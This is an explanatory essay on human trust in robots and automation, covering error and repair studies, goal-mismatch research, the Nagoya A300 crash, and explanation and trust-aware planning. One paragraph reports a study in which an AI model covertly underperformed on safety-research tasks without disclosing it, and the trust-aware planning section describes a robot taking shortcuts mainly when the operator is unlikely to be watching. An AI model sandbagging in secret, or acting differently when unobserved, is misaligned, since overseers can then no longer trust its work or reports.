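
How much an error lowers trust depends partly on luck. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people tried to recognise images they had seen earlier. In each of 40 trials, they answered alone, saw an automated recommendation, gave a final answer and rated their trust. A wrong recommendation lowered trust more when the final answer was also wrong. An operator might similarly forgive the robot's early exit if the corridor turns out to be empty but resent it if rescuers later find someone there, even though the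 decision was equally sound in both cases.

Repeated failures also test the Bayes calculation. With the same numbers as before, a second unexplained turn would lower the operator's belief from 0.59 to 0.19, a larger drop than the first turn caused. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) tested 54 people who solved six shape puzzles with a one-armed robot that failed in the second, fourth and sixth. The robot either froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged, or failed to close its gripper and carried on as if it held something.

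Average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 on a seven-point scale after the first failure, but did not change significantly between the second and the third. Tabatabaei and colleagues also cite an experiment by Nesset and others in which the first failure lowered trust more than later ones did. This may be because people who have seen a robot freeze no longer think that good robots hardly ever do, so they learn less from the next freeze.

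Varying the type of failure made no significant difference to trust, but participants thought the robot was less intelligent when its second failure was of a new kind than when it repeated the first.

### Apologies, explanations and promises

Trust repair is an attempt to restore trust after a violation, which Esterwood and Robert (2022) say can be "actual or perceived". The battery case is a perceived violation, since the robot did nothing wrong. Connor Esterwood's *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes how researchers think the usual strategies work. An apology encourages forgiveness, and a promise turns attention from the past to future behaviour. A denial shifts the blame elsewhere, often with inaccurate information. An explanation gives the person information.

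Of these, an explanation is the obvious remedy for a misunderstanding, because it gives the operator the information she was missing. An apology for turning back could make things worse, because she may reasonably conclude that the robot made a mistake, when she needed to hear about the battery reserve. A promise not to turn back again would be worse still, because keeping it would leave the robot inside the building with a flat battery.

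Attempts to repair trust have little effect on average. Esterwood and Lionel Robert pooled 22 studies, with 3,763 participants, that compared a repair attempt with no attempt. Apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood called the overall benefit so small that it is "not practically meaningful", as Hindi (2025) reports in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*. That average may understate the value of explaining a misunderstanding, because the operator learns that nothing was broken, as in the case of the battery reserve. An operator who hears why a robot's gripper failed still has a robot with an unreliable gripper.

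A robot's apology seems to improve people's feelings more than their expectations of how it will perform. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), participants felt better about the interaction after a robot apologised for a scripted failure, but their belief in its reliability and capability only partly recovered. This is reasonable, since an apology is not evidence that the robot will do better.

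In a study by Tabatabaei and colleagues, a robot sometimes ignored its failure, sometimes said that something might have gone wrong, and sometimes named the fault and apologised for it. After a misplaced piece or a failed grasp, people trusted the robot more if it acknowledged the fault in either way than if it said nothing. Trust did not differ significantly between the two acknowledgements, even though the robot also corrected these faults when it named them. After a freeze, acknowledgement made no difference, perhaps because the robot had already started moving again by itself.

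The evidence on promises is mixed. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe an experiment by Karli and others in which a promise to do better raised trust more than an explanation did. But in Nesset's experiment, when a robot made a promise and then failed again, trust fell further than if the robot had said nothing. A promise raises expectations, so it suits a robot that has fixed the problem.

Wadley (2023), in *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes*, reports a study in which apologies, denials, explanations and promises all failed to restore trust fully after three mistakes. Webb and colleagues point out that, when a robot keeps making mistakes, there may be no time to repair the damage from one mistake before the next. This is plausible, because players in their game took several further tasks to regain their trust.

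Choosing an explanation by how much trust it restores is dangerous. People respond well to explanations that attribute a failure to the surroundings, and the students at Fort Sill became more trusting of an aid that did not deserve it. A designer who measured success by trust regained could end up with a robot that gives smoke as the reason for every failure. An explanation helps the operator's judgement only if it is true and the robot would give a different explanation when it was itself at fault.

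### Managing trust during the mission

Webb and Hunt argue that repair is too narrow an aim, because trust shifts throughout a mission even when nothing identifiable goes wrong. They propose "satisficing" trust instead, which means keeping it at a level good enough for the task. The level required also changes. An operator needs less trust in a slow robot mapping an empty building than in an unreliable drone flying near civilians.

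In one proposal, the robot estimates how much its teammates trust it and compares the estimate with the trust the next task requires. If they trust it too little, it can try to raise their trust, for example with an explanation, or reduce the trust required by handing some control back to the person. If they trust it too much, it can warn them that it may not be able to do the next task.

The firefighting game supports measuring trust during the work. In the group that got no reason, trust ratings fell by almost half at the moment of the refusal, but questionnaire scores from before and after the game differed by only about 9%. Questionnaires given only before and after a mission would have missed most of that fall, and with it the minutes in which a real firefighter might have stopped calling the robot.

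Surveys are impractical in an emergency such as a building fire, so Webb and Hunt suggest inferring trust from behaviour. In an earlier experiment by their group, 22 participants each searched a large test area with two wheeled robots, and the experimenters interrupted communication with the robots in one condition. Changes in trust correlated with how closely the person's movements were synchronised with those of the robot they used most. One participant said, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust," and noted that in a real gas leak the robot's failure to come would have been fatal.

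A correlation in 22 people is weak evidence for a trust meter, and the behavioural signs are ambiguous because operators also take over for reasons other than distrust. Webb and Hunt suggest combining several signs in a probabilistic model to reduce the errors this causes, but the scheme as a whole is still a proposal.

Handing back control requires less guessing about the operator's state of mind. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions* found that people became less willing to give a robot work after as few as two errors. It suggests that after repeated errors, the robot should automatically check its work, ask a person for confirmation or switch to a safer fallback.

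Neither approach lets the robot identify why trust has fallen. If the operator is watching it closely because she does not know about the battery reserve, it should explain the reserve. If she has noticed a damaged sensor that the robot's checks missed, a confident explanation would lead her to dismiss a valid concern. A robot that cannot tell these cases apart could report its battery level, the reserve and the charge it needs to return, so that she can check the explanation against what she sees.

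## When the human and the system pursue different goals

When the search robot turned back to protect its battery, it was still serving its operator's purpose, and she could have learned this from an honest explanation. If it had turned back to finish a map, an honest explanation would have confirmed her suspicion that it was not serving her purpose. How much trust she should lose, and what could restore it, depend on how her goals relate to the robot's.

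### Three gaps

A search robot may be programmed to produce a complete map while its operator wants to find survivors, so either can succeed while the other fails. An operator who discovers this difference has good reason to expect less of the robot, and her trust should stay low until someone changes the robot's goal.

In other cases, the human and the system have the same goals but rank them differently. *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling* (Li and Zhang, 2023) gives an example from a disaster site. A person tells a robot to keep helping an injured victim, but the robot has detected a gas leak that could kill everyone there. Both aim to rescue the victim and stop the leak, but they disagree about which comes first. Only the robots can measure the gas in this scenario, so a report from the robot might end the disagreement. If the person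 knew about the leak and still wanted to save the victim first, more information would not help.

When a person's order conflicts with its plan, a robot in Li and Zhang's system can obey, decline and name the building it will go to instead, or report what it has sensed and ask the person to decide again. Li and Zhang define a robot's level of autonomy as the probability that it keeps to its own plan in such a conflict. Their method adjusts this level to an estimate of the person's trust and is also designed to build that trust. In a user study, it improved the team's work and people's acceptance of the robots, compared with a method that did not take trust into account.

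Finally, the operator and the robot may have the same goals in the same order of priority, but the operator cannot be sure of this, and the robot's software may contain no estimate of her priorities. The robot then asks for confirmation at every junction, while she keeps interrupting the search to check what it is doing. The firefighting game probably included a case like this, since most players presumably wanted the robot to finish the evacuation.

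If an operator cannot see what goals her robots have, she may be unable to tell one that is searching for survivors, as she wants, from one that is only making a map. If she assumes both are equally likely to find survivors, she expects too much of the map-making robot and too little of the rescue robot.

### The accident at Nagoya

On 26 April 1994, China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300-600R from Taipei, crashed at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), by Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, reconstructs the flight from the cockpit voice and data recorders. For about half a minute, the pilots were trying to land while the autopilot was in go-around mode, which is used to abandon a landing and climb.

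Two surfaces on the tail, the elevators and the horizontal stabiliser, raise or lower the aircraft's nose. A pilot lowers the nose by pushing the control wheel forward, which moves the elevators. The autopilot can separately move the stabiliser, to which the elevators are hinged and which has about three times their surface area.

| Local time | Crew | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| 20:14:05 | The first officer, flying by hand at about 1,070 feet, trips the go-around lever by accident, then pushes the wheel to keep descending | Thrust increases and the flight guidance switches to go-around mode |
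| 20:14:18 | One of the pilots engages both autopilots | The autopilots start in go-around mode |
| 20:14:20 to 20:14:37 | The first officer keeps pushing, which moves the elevators nose-down | The stabiliser moves almost to its nose-up limit |
| 20:14:49 | The first officer disengages the autopilots and then reports, "I still cannot push it down" | The stabiliser stays where it is |
| 20:14:57 | The crew continues the approach, losing speed | Stall protection increases thrust sharply, which pushes the nose up |
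| 20:15:03 | The captain takes over and pushes the wheel as far as it will go | The aircraft begins to climb |
| 20:15:11 | The captain gives up the landing and increases thrust to go around | The aircraft climbs steeply |

When the captain finally decided to go around, he adopted the goal that the autopilot had been pursuing less than half a minute earlier. By then, sharing that goal did not help, because extra thrust made the nose rise even faster with the stabiliser in that position. The nose reached about 53 degrees above the horizon, the aircraft stalled, and it hit the ground at 20:15:45.

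The pilots knew something about the automation's goal. The captain immediately noticed that the first officer had tripped the lever, told him to "disengage it", and later pointed out twice that the aircraft was in go-around mode. But the crew failed to change the mode. Pressing the land mode button was not enough, because they first had to select other modes for both horizontal and vertical guidance.

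The pilots also did not understand how the autopilot would respond to their resistance. The investigators think the captain may have believed, from his experience on the Boeing 747, that a pilot could override the autopilot by hand. He may also have been unaware that the autopilots were on, or have assumed that the first officer had already cancelled go-around mode.

The design made this belief easy to hold. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airbus 300B4-622R* explains that a push of more than 15 kilograms on the wheel disconnected the autopilot in most modes, but not in land or go-around mode. In those two modes, the pilot could overpower the autopilot's control of the elevators, but the autopilot would then move the stabiliser the other way to hold its planned path. The autopilot could not detect that the crew wanted to land, and in effect treated the first officer's push as a disturbance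 to correct.

The crew had little chance of noticing this. The sound that normally accompanied stabiliser movement was off because the autopilot was engaged, and the position indicators were on the central console, where a pilot looking at the runway could not see them. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission lists the lack of a direct warning and the crew's insufficient understanding of mode changes and overrides among twelve causal factors. It also blames unclear descriptions in the manufacturer's manual.

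Similar struggles had occurred before. In 1985 the crew of another A300 tried to descend below the altitude the autopilot was holding, and in 1989 a captain approaching Helsinki accidentally tripped the go-around levers. In June 1993 Airbus recommended a software change that would let a strong push disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet. China Airlines had put off installing it on the aircraft that crashed. After the accident, the authorities made it mandatory. With the change, the autopilot still has no information about the pilot's intentions, but it disconnects instead of counteracting the push.

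Nagoya shows a failure of joint work, but it does not measure lost trust. Nobody asked the pilots how much they trusted the automation, and their recorded words express more puzzlement than distrust. If anything, they may have trusted it too much, since the investigators think the first officer may have engaged the autopilots instinctively for help. If the crew had lost trust in the autopilots and disconnected them at 20:14:20, the stabiliser would have stopped near its normal position. Japan's aviation authority later advised that if the aircraft behaves abnormally in these modes, pilots should check whether the autopilot is on and, if it is, disconnect it and take over.

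The accident therefore supports the Defense Science Board's concern that mismatched goals make a system less trustworthy. To find out whether mismatched goals also lower people's trust, researchers have to vary the goals and ask people how much they trust the system.

### Cruise controls with the driver's priorities

In *Trust in Smart Systems* (2012), Frank Verberne, Jaap Ham and Cees Midden tested whether people trust adaptive cruise control, which regulates a car's speed by accelerating and braking, more when it shares their driving goals. The 57 participants read about systems that either shared their goals or did not, and judged the ones that did more trustworthy and more acceptable. But safety was one of the goals, so participants may just have preferred a car that sounded safe.

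The three researchers' replication with 61 participants, *Trusting Automation Technology for Safer Roads* (2012), left out safety. Participants ranked comfort, energy efficiency and speed by importance. They then read about three cruise controls: one that only advised the driver when to accelerate or brake, one that accelerated and braked by itself and kept the driver informed, and one that did this without giving any information. Each description showed the participant's ranking and the system's, which were identical for some participants and reversed for the rest. All the systems had the same three goals, so the experiment tested a difference in priorities.

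Participants rated the systems' trustworthiness at an average of 4.40 on a seven-point scale when the systems shared their ranking, and 3.95 when the systems' ranking was reversed. The difference, about half a standard deviation, was statistically significant on a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction, but would have narrowly missed the usual threshold on a two-tailed test. A one-tailed test is easier to justify in a replication, but the evidence is still fairly weak.

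Acceptability differed more clearly, averaging 0.58 with shared priorities and −0.10 with reversed ones on a scale from −2 to +2. A driver in a hurry may consider a fuel-saving cruise control reliable and still not want it.

The system's level of autonomy affected trustworthiness more than its priorities did. The system that only gave advice scored 4.78, the one that acted and informed the driver scored 4.10, and the one that acted without informing the driver scored 3.65. This may be because a driver who keeps control of the pedals risks little by listening to advice. The effect of shared priorities did not vary significantly between the three systems.

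The main limitation is that participants read descriptions instead of driving. They saw the two rankings together, so nobody had to discover the mismatch from the car's behaviour. On the road, some drivers might never notice that their cruise control prioritised saving fuel over speed, while others might become more annoyed every time it braked early. Participants also had no record of the systems' performance, so they had little to judge by except goals and the level of automation. Experienced drivers might give goals less weight.

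### Values in a hostage rescue

Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021), in *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, studied values, which are broader than the goals of a particular task. In their study, 89 participants completed a questionnaire on ten basic values, such as security, benevolence and achievement. Each participant then got advice from five software agents about entering a building to save a hostage. All five agents reported traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear, but each added advice that expressed a different pair of values. The first agent's advice expressed the participant's two most important values, the second agent's expressed the next two, and so on.

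This manipulation failed. Participants felt that they had more in common with the second and third agents than with the first, which was supposed to match them best. Mehrotra and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire measured what people value in general, while a hostage rescue makes security and certain other values more important than usual. Participants may also have read unintended values into the advice.

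The researchers therefore dropped the planned comparison and used participants' own ratings of similarity. These ratings correlated moderately with trust (0.46) and with the agent's perceived benevolence (0.47). Over 72% of participants chose to enter the building with the agent they had rated highest on both similarity and trust. Of the 55 who explained their choice, 42% mentioned common values and 23% mentioned balanced advice.

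The correlation does not show that similar values caused the trust. People who liked an agent's advice may have rated it highly on everything, including how much it resembled them. But all five agents had the same sensors and reported the same evidence, so differences in their apparent skill probably do not explain the result. The failed manipulation also suggests that matching a system to its operator's general outlook may still leave it with the wrong priorities for a particular task.

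The same pattern appears among language models. In *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust* (2025), simulated characters with assigned values talked and then rated how much they trusted one another. Characters with more similar values gave higher ratings, regardless of the language or topic. This isn't evidence about human trust, because the models may only be reproducing an association that is common in human writing.

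How well a system performs may depend on what the work is for. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research, against about 16% on matched tasks framed as research into AI capabilities. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse work on the safety tasks. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, although OpenAI did not find the exact cause. An operator who had seen only the capabilities work would have expected too much of the model on the safety work.

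### Priorities as numbers

To study priorities more precisely, researchers write them as a reward function, a formula that scores each outcome. The formula contains features, which are the things that matter, and a weight for each feature that shows how much it matters. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, use a formula with two features, harm and delay:

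**reward = −(w × harm) − ((1 − w) × delay)**

The weight w runs from 0 to 1. A person with w = 0.8 cares four times as much about a unit of harm as about a unit of delay, and a person with w = 0.5 cares about both equally.

In Bhat and colleagues' task, a soldier searches a series of buildings that may contain a threat. A recommender system advises the soldier either to go straight in or to wait for an armoured robot, which gives full protection. In their simulation, meeting a threat unprotected costs 10 units of harm and waiting costs 10 units of delay. If the chance of a threat is p, going straight in has an expected cost of 10 × p × w, and waiting costs 10 × (1 − w). Waiting is therefore better when:

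**p > (1 − w) ÷ w**

Waiting is worthwhile for a soldier with w = 0.8 when the chance of a threat is above 25%, and for a recommender with w = 0.6 when it is above 67%. They agree about buildings where the chance is 10% or 90%, but disagree where it is 40%. A soldier who had worked with this recommender only in very safe or very dangerous buildings would have had no sign that its priorities differed from the soldier's.

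In the simulation, soldiers lost trust in a recommender with different priorities mainly when threats were common. When threats were rare, even a reckless recommender's advice usually turned out well, so the soldiers had little reason to trust it less.

Shared priorities did not guarantee trust either. When the soldier and the recommender were both extremely cautious, trust was generally very low. The recommender chose the action with the best expected result, but the simulated soldier judged that choice by the actual result. If a building turned out to be empty, the soldier counted the wait as wasted time, even though it would have made the same choice. This follows from how Bhat and colleagues built the simulated soldiers, and real soldiers may be better at recognising a sensible precaution. Still, the result suggests that a person can fully share a system's priorities and yet conclude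 that it is too cautious.

### A robot that learns its partner's priorities

A system can use inverse reinforcement learning to estimate a person's weights from that person's choices. Bhat and colleagues' version models a soldier as sometimes following the recommender's advice out of trust, and otherwise tending to choose whatever the soldier's own weights favour. The recommender uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of the weights after each choice.

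For example, suppose the recommender assigns equal probability to a soldier having a weight of w = 0.9 or w = 0.5, and suppose the soldier's trust is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The recommender advises going straight into a building that has a 30% chance of containing a threat. With the simulation's settings, the probability that the soldier refuses is 0.34 if w = 0.9 and 0.01 if w = 0.5. After a refusal, the recommender therefore assigns a probability of about 97% to the higher weight.

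The recommender learns much less when the soldier accepts its advice, because the soldier may have followed it out of trust. Acceptance lowers the probability of the higher weight from 50% to 40%, or only to 48% if trust is 0.9. When its partner is trusting, the system therefore has fewer chances to detect that their priorities differ.

Bhat, Shi and two colleagues ran experiments in which 54 students played a video game version of the task. Each student completed three 40-building missions, each with a different recommender. The first recommender assumed that the student shared its weights. The second learned the student's weights and used them to predict what the student would do, but still based its advice on its own weights. The third learned the student's weights and adopted them.

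In the first experiment, earlier data gave the recommenders a good initial estimate of what students at that university typically wanted. In the second, they had no such estimate.

| | Assumes shared weights | Learns weights, keeps its own | Learns and adopts weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, good starting estimate (30 people) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Average trust, no starting estimate (24 people) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
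| Trust at end of mission, no starting estimate | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Times students followed advice, out of 40, no starting estimate | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |

When the starting estimate was good, almost nothing was left to learn, and students trusted the recommenders about equally. They even said they would rely less on the one that adopted their weights than on the one that assumed they shared its weights. Bhat and Shi suggest that the first one's small adjustments made it harder to predict.

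When the recommender had no good starting estimate of a student's priorities, adopting those priorities raised average trust by about half. Learning the priorities without acting on them made hardly any difference to trust.

This is the most direct evidence so far that a mismatch in priorities lowers trust during a task. Trust differed substantially between the recommenders, but the team's performance, scored by each student's own stated priorities, did not differ significantly. Students still felt that they had done better with the recommender that adapted. One reason the scores were similar may be that students could reject bad advice, which would still have lowered their opinion of the recommender.

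The experiment does not show how students interpreted the bad advice. They may have thought that the recommender had a different goal, or that it was bad at predicting threats. Either belief would lower a general trust rating, but only the first would be a doubt about the recommender's goals. The sample was also small, and the task had only two goals and two possible actions.

Bhat and colleagues describe a similar result from a study by Natarajan and others, in which people trusted automated vehicles more when the vehicles kept adapting their driving style to the passengers' changing preferences.

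### Testing whether a person knows the robot's goals

An operator may hold the same priorities as a robot without knowing it, so a comparison of their weights cannot show whether they have a mutual understanding. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, propose four tests of whether a person understands a robot's reward function:

- **Free response:** the person describes in their own words what the robot takes into account and how important each factor is.
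- **Feature selection:** the person picks the relevant features from a list, which also includes irrelevant ones, and gives them weights.
- **Preference questions:** the person looks at several possible courses of action and picks the one the robot would consider best. The score is the proportion of correct answers.
- **Best demonstration:** the person shows what they think the robot should do, given its reward function.

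The scores for free response and feature selection use the same formula. The researcher lists the features the person named and how the person ranked each pair, then does the same for the robot. The score is the number of items that appear on both lists divided by the number of distinct items across the two lists.

Suppose the search robot ranks the map first, survivors second and battery third. Its list has six items: three features and three pairwise rankings. One operator knows about survivors and the battery and ranks them correctly, but doesn't know about the map. This operator has three of the six items and scores 0.5. Another operator knows all three features but thinks survivors come before the map. She shares five items with the robot and adds one wrong one, which makes seven distinct items across the two lists, so she scores 5 ÷ 7, or about 0.71.

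The second operator gets the higher score even though she is wrong about the robot's main purpose. The demonstration test could reveal her mistake. Her score on that test is the reward her route would earn under the robot's formula, divided by the best possible reward. If she sends the robot towards voices and earns 40 points, when a thorough mapping route would earn the maximum of 100, she scores 0.4.

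Conversely, someone may recite every weight correctly and still be unable to predict which corridor the robot will take. Sanneman and Shah therefore recommend using all four tests. They returned to the question in *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming* (2023).

A perfect score on Sanneman and Shah's tests shows that the operator understands the robot's goals, but not that she shares them. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) presents a measure of agreement that compares a person's ranking of possible courses of behaviour with the ranking implied by the reward function. An operator who did well on the tests but then found low agreement would have good reason to distrust the robot. If both results were high, a remaining lack of trust would more likely come from doubts about the robot's skill.

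These methods work best when person and robot represent the task using the same features. *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023) argues that they usually don't. For example, the operator may want the robot to move quietly near trapped people, but its software has no feature for noise. When she steers it away from a thin wall, the software can interpret the correction only through the features it has, and may infer that she dislikes narrow corridors. Even if its weights on survivors, battery and map matched hers exactly, the robot would still behave in ways she objects to.

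*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) proposes that a robot should name the feature it is uncertain about before it asks a person for a demonstration. The paper describes a user study that compares this approach with a request that gives no context and a request made after the robot shows what it would currently do. The hypothesis is that people who know which feature is in doubt will give more useful demonstrations. The request could also help the operator calibrate her trust. If the robot tells her that it does not know how much noise matters, she has reason to expect less of it beside a frightened survivor, but not in an empty stairwell.

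## When one side does not know the limits on the task

An operator and a system can have the same goal and priorities but differ on what is allowed or possible in pursuing that goal. A good plan looks wasteful to an operator who does not know about a limit the system is following. The system may also produce an efficient but unacceptable plan because it lacks or ignores one of the operator's limits.

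### Why a sound plan can look poor

Planning software works from a model of the task, which contains the starting situation, the goal and the available actions. For each action, the model includes its requirements, its effects and the resources it uses, such as time. The best plan is the sequence of actions that reaches the goal with the fewest resources without breaking a rule in the model. The operator also has a model of the task, mostly in her head, and judges the plan by it.

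Suppose the search robot has to check rooms A, B and C, and starts with 60% of its charge. Its operator expects a single trip of 12 minutes, which would use 55%. But the robot's software forbids it to finish a trip with less than 15% left. The robot therefore checks A and B, returns to the entrance to recharge, and then goes back in for C. (The numbers are invented.)

| Plan | In the robot's model | In the operator's model |
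|---|---|---|
| One trip | Forbidden, because it ends with 5% charge | 12 minutes, the best plan |
| Two trips | 20 minutes, the best plan | 20 minutes, of which 8 are wasted |

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, turn this situation into a problem that a computer can solve. Write C(π, M) for the cost of plan π in model M, and C\*(M) for the cost of the best plan in that model. A forbidden plan has infinite cost. The robot's plan needs an explanation when it is the best plan in the robot's model but not in the human's:

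**C(π, M_robot) = C\*(M_robot), but C(π, M_human) > C\*(M_human)**

Model reconciliation means changing the human's model until the robot's plan is the best one there too. If ε is the set of changes, a complete explanation satisfies:

**C(π, M_human + ε) = C\*(M_human + ε)**

In the example, the operator only needs to add the battery rule to her model to see that a single trip is impossible and two trips are the best option.

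The robot could instead do what she expects, which researchers call explicable planning. This saves the robot from having to explain itself, but the expected plan is often less efficient and sometimes impossible. Here it would break the battery rule, so the robot has to explain its own plan or leave her puzzled.

### The smallest explanation that works

The robot's model may differ from the operator's in many ways, most of them irrelevant to the plan in question. Suppose the operator does not know about the battery rule, a charging socket on the first floor, the lack of power on that floor, or a collapsed stairwell in another wing. The robot could report all four facts, but a busy operator would then have to work out which one matters. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore look for a minimally complete explanation, the shortest one that makes the plan the best in the operator's updated model.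 In this example, the robot would need to explain only the battery rule.

However, a short explanation can stop making sense once the operator learns more. If she later hears about the socket, she will wonder why the robot went all the way back to the entrance to recharge. To prevent this, the robot could explain both the battery rule and the power cut at the start. This is a minimally monotonic explanation, the shortest one that will hold no matter which of the other facts she learns later. It suits a long mission, while the shorter version may be enough for a single search.

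Finding the shortest explanation can take a lot of computing, because each difference between the models can be either included or left out. Ten differences allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible explanations. In one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten. But the explanations were often short. On simulated rover tasks with ten differences, one or two facts were enough.

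The method makes the strong assumptions that the robot has an accurate copy of the operator's model, which in practice it would have to learn, and that the operator can work out the best plan herself once she has the missing fact. Several explanations may also tie for shortest. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) describes research in which people valued some of these explanations more than others, although they were equivalent in theory.

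Chakraborti and colleagues also require every change to agree with the robot's own model. Without that rule, a planner could search for the shortest convincing explanation, even if it was false.

### Tests with people

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, tested the idea in a mock search-and-rescue task. They first asked people to play the robot and explain its route to a teammate whose map was out of date. The 12 participants who had no limit on length mostly marked every difference between the maps. The researchers asked another ten to use as little information as possible, and most of the explanations from this group were minimally complete. People therefore seem to find such explanations natural when communication is limited. Many in the first group also added written comments, so they seem to have found a list of corrections insufficient.

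In the second experiment, 27 people played the outside commander. They saw 12 routes, one at a time, and decided whether each was the best possible or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. After an explanation, participants usually judged the route correctly. Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased during the study.

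This is encouraging but weak evidence about trust. Nobody worked with a robot that gave no explanations, so trust might have risen simply because the robot's routes kept turning out to be sound.

In the experiment, explanations let the robot use routes with a lower plan cost. The robot's own best routes had an average plan cost of 5.5 units and took 2.5 facts to explain. Routes that matched the commander's map needed no explanation but had a plan cost of 16, while compromise routes had a plan cost of 8.5 and took one fact to explain. People cannot always tell that a plan is the best one, even by their own model. Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when a route matched their map.

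### When the robot chooses between the expected plan and the cheaper one

A robot that does many tasks for the same operator could explain itself or act as expected at first, and save effort later once she trusts it. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi and Sreedharan, 2021) describes a planner that does this. It represents the operator's trust as one of several levels and assumes that she watches the robot less often as her trust increases.

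In this model, trust rises by one level when the robot follows the plan the person expects. If the robot takes a more efficient but surprising course while she isn't watching, trust still rises, because she learns only that it reached its goal. If she is watching, trust may stay the same or fall, and a fall is more likely the odder the plan looks. She may also stop the robot before it finishes.

Suppose the search robot can reach a room in 16 minutes by a long route, or in 10 by a corridor that the operator's old map shows as blocked. If she sees it heading for the corridor, she will stop it, and the confusion will bring the total to 30 minutes. If ω is the probability that she is watching, the expected time by the corridor is 10 × (1 − ω) + 30 × ω minutes. The times are invented, but the values of ω below are estimates from the people in Zahedi and Sreedharan's experiment.

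| Operator's trust | Chance that she watches | Expected time by the corridor | Quicker choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 72% | 24.4 minutes | Long route |
| Second | 64% | 22.8 minutes | Long route |
| Third | 52% | 20.5 minutes | Long route |
| Highest | 23% | 14.7 minutes | Corridor |

The full planner also accounts for later tasks. Taking the long route now may be worthwhile because it builds trust that will make shortcuts possible later.

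Zahedi and Sreedharan recruited 79 people, mostly engineering and computing students, to supervise a simulated robot for ten rounds. In each round, participants could watch the robot and stop it if necessary, or earn extra points by labelling images. The participants' map differed from the robot's, so the robot's most efficient plan looked wrong to them. The trust-aware robot followed the plan participants expected at the two lower levels of trust and the most efficient plan at the two higher ones.

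By the last round, people's trust in this robot was 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for a robot that always took the most efficient plan and 0.55 for one that chose at random. Since the most efficient plans did reach the goal, the score of 0.39 is good evidence that a mismatch in maps can keep trust low even when the robot is competent. However, the analysis left out anyone who watched the robot in three rounds or fewer, and these may have been the most trusting people.

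Trust grew fastest when the robot always did what people expected, but that policy's total cost, including the time people spent watching, averaged 3,170, compared with 156 for the trust-aware policy. The gap depends heavily on one of the four tasks, in which the expected route had a cost of 500 and the lowest-cost route a cost of 19. In the other three, the expected route's cost was roughly one and a third to just over two times that of the lowest-cost route. The trust-aware policy should therefore reduce total cost in most settings, but seldom by 95%.

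In this scheme, trust can rise without mutual understanding improving. The operator may still believe that the corridor is blocked, and trust the robot because she has stopped watching it. Zahedi and Sreedharan assume that the robot's model of the task is correct, in which case it does no harm that she isn't watching. They suggest that a robot unsure of its model should account for the risk of failing while nobody is watching, so that it does not aim for complete trust. A simpler safeguard might be for the robot to tell her afterwards that the corridor was open, so that she can correct her map.

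### Telling drivers about the limits beforehand

Robots usually explain their actions after a surprise, but a manufacturer can describe a system's limits before anyone uses it. Researchers have tested this with automated cars, which often work only on certain roads or in certain weather. When such a car is about to leave those conditions, it makes a take-over request, a signal that the driver must take control.

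In a driving simulator at Ulm University, 31 people played Tetris while their car drove itself on a motorway. They knew it could drive itself only under certain conditions, and they had practised taking over. Their trust still fell from 5.52 to 5.28 on a seven-point scale after the first request to take over during the drive, but returned to 5.52 after more automated driving. Trust fell again after a second request near the end and had not recovered by the final rating.

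A take-over request means that the car has detected its limit and is working as designed. These results suggest that people still lose a little trust, even when they know that a limit exists, perhaps because the request reminds them of what the car cannot do.

A second experiment, with 47 people, tested a fuller explanation, but of a malfunction instead of a take-over. Before the drive, the researchers told half the participants that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors and make the car stop at the roadside. These participants also practised such a stop. During the drive, the malfunction happened to some people in each half:

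| | Before the malfunction | Just after it | After more driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little advance information (11 people) | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Explanation and practice (12 people) | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

Trust dipped significantly only among people with little advance information. Hearing about the weakness had not made the others trust the car less, since both groups trusted it about equally before setting out. In the firefighting game, a reason given after the refusal helped trust recover but hardly reduced the initial fall. An advance explanation may work better because the event is then less surprising, as in the Bayes example. But the groups in the car experiment were small, and the effect of the explanation cannot be separated from that of the practice.

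*Calibrating Trust through Knowledge* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2018) examined a case where a car's limits are dangerous. Participants sat in the passenger seat of a simulated self-driving car with an emergency stop button. On each drive of about ten minutes, the car met up to five hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. One version of the car could handle only one of the five hazards, and the other could handle four. Participants gained points for time in automated mode and for necessary stops, and lost points for unnecessary stops. If the car crashed, they lost 10,000 points and the drive ended.

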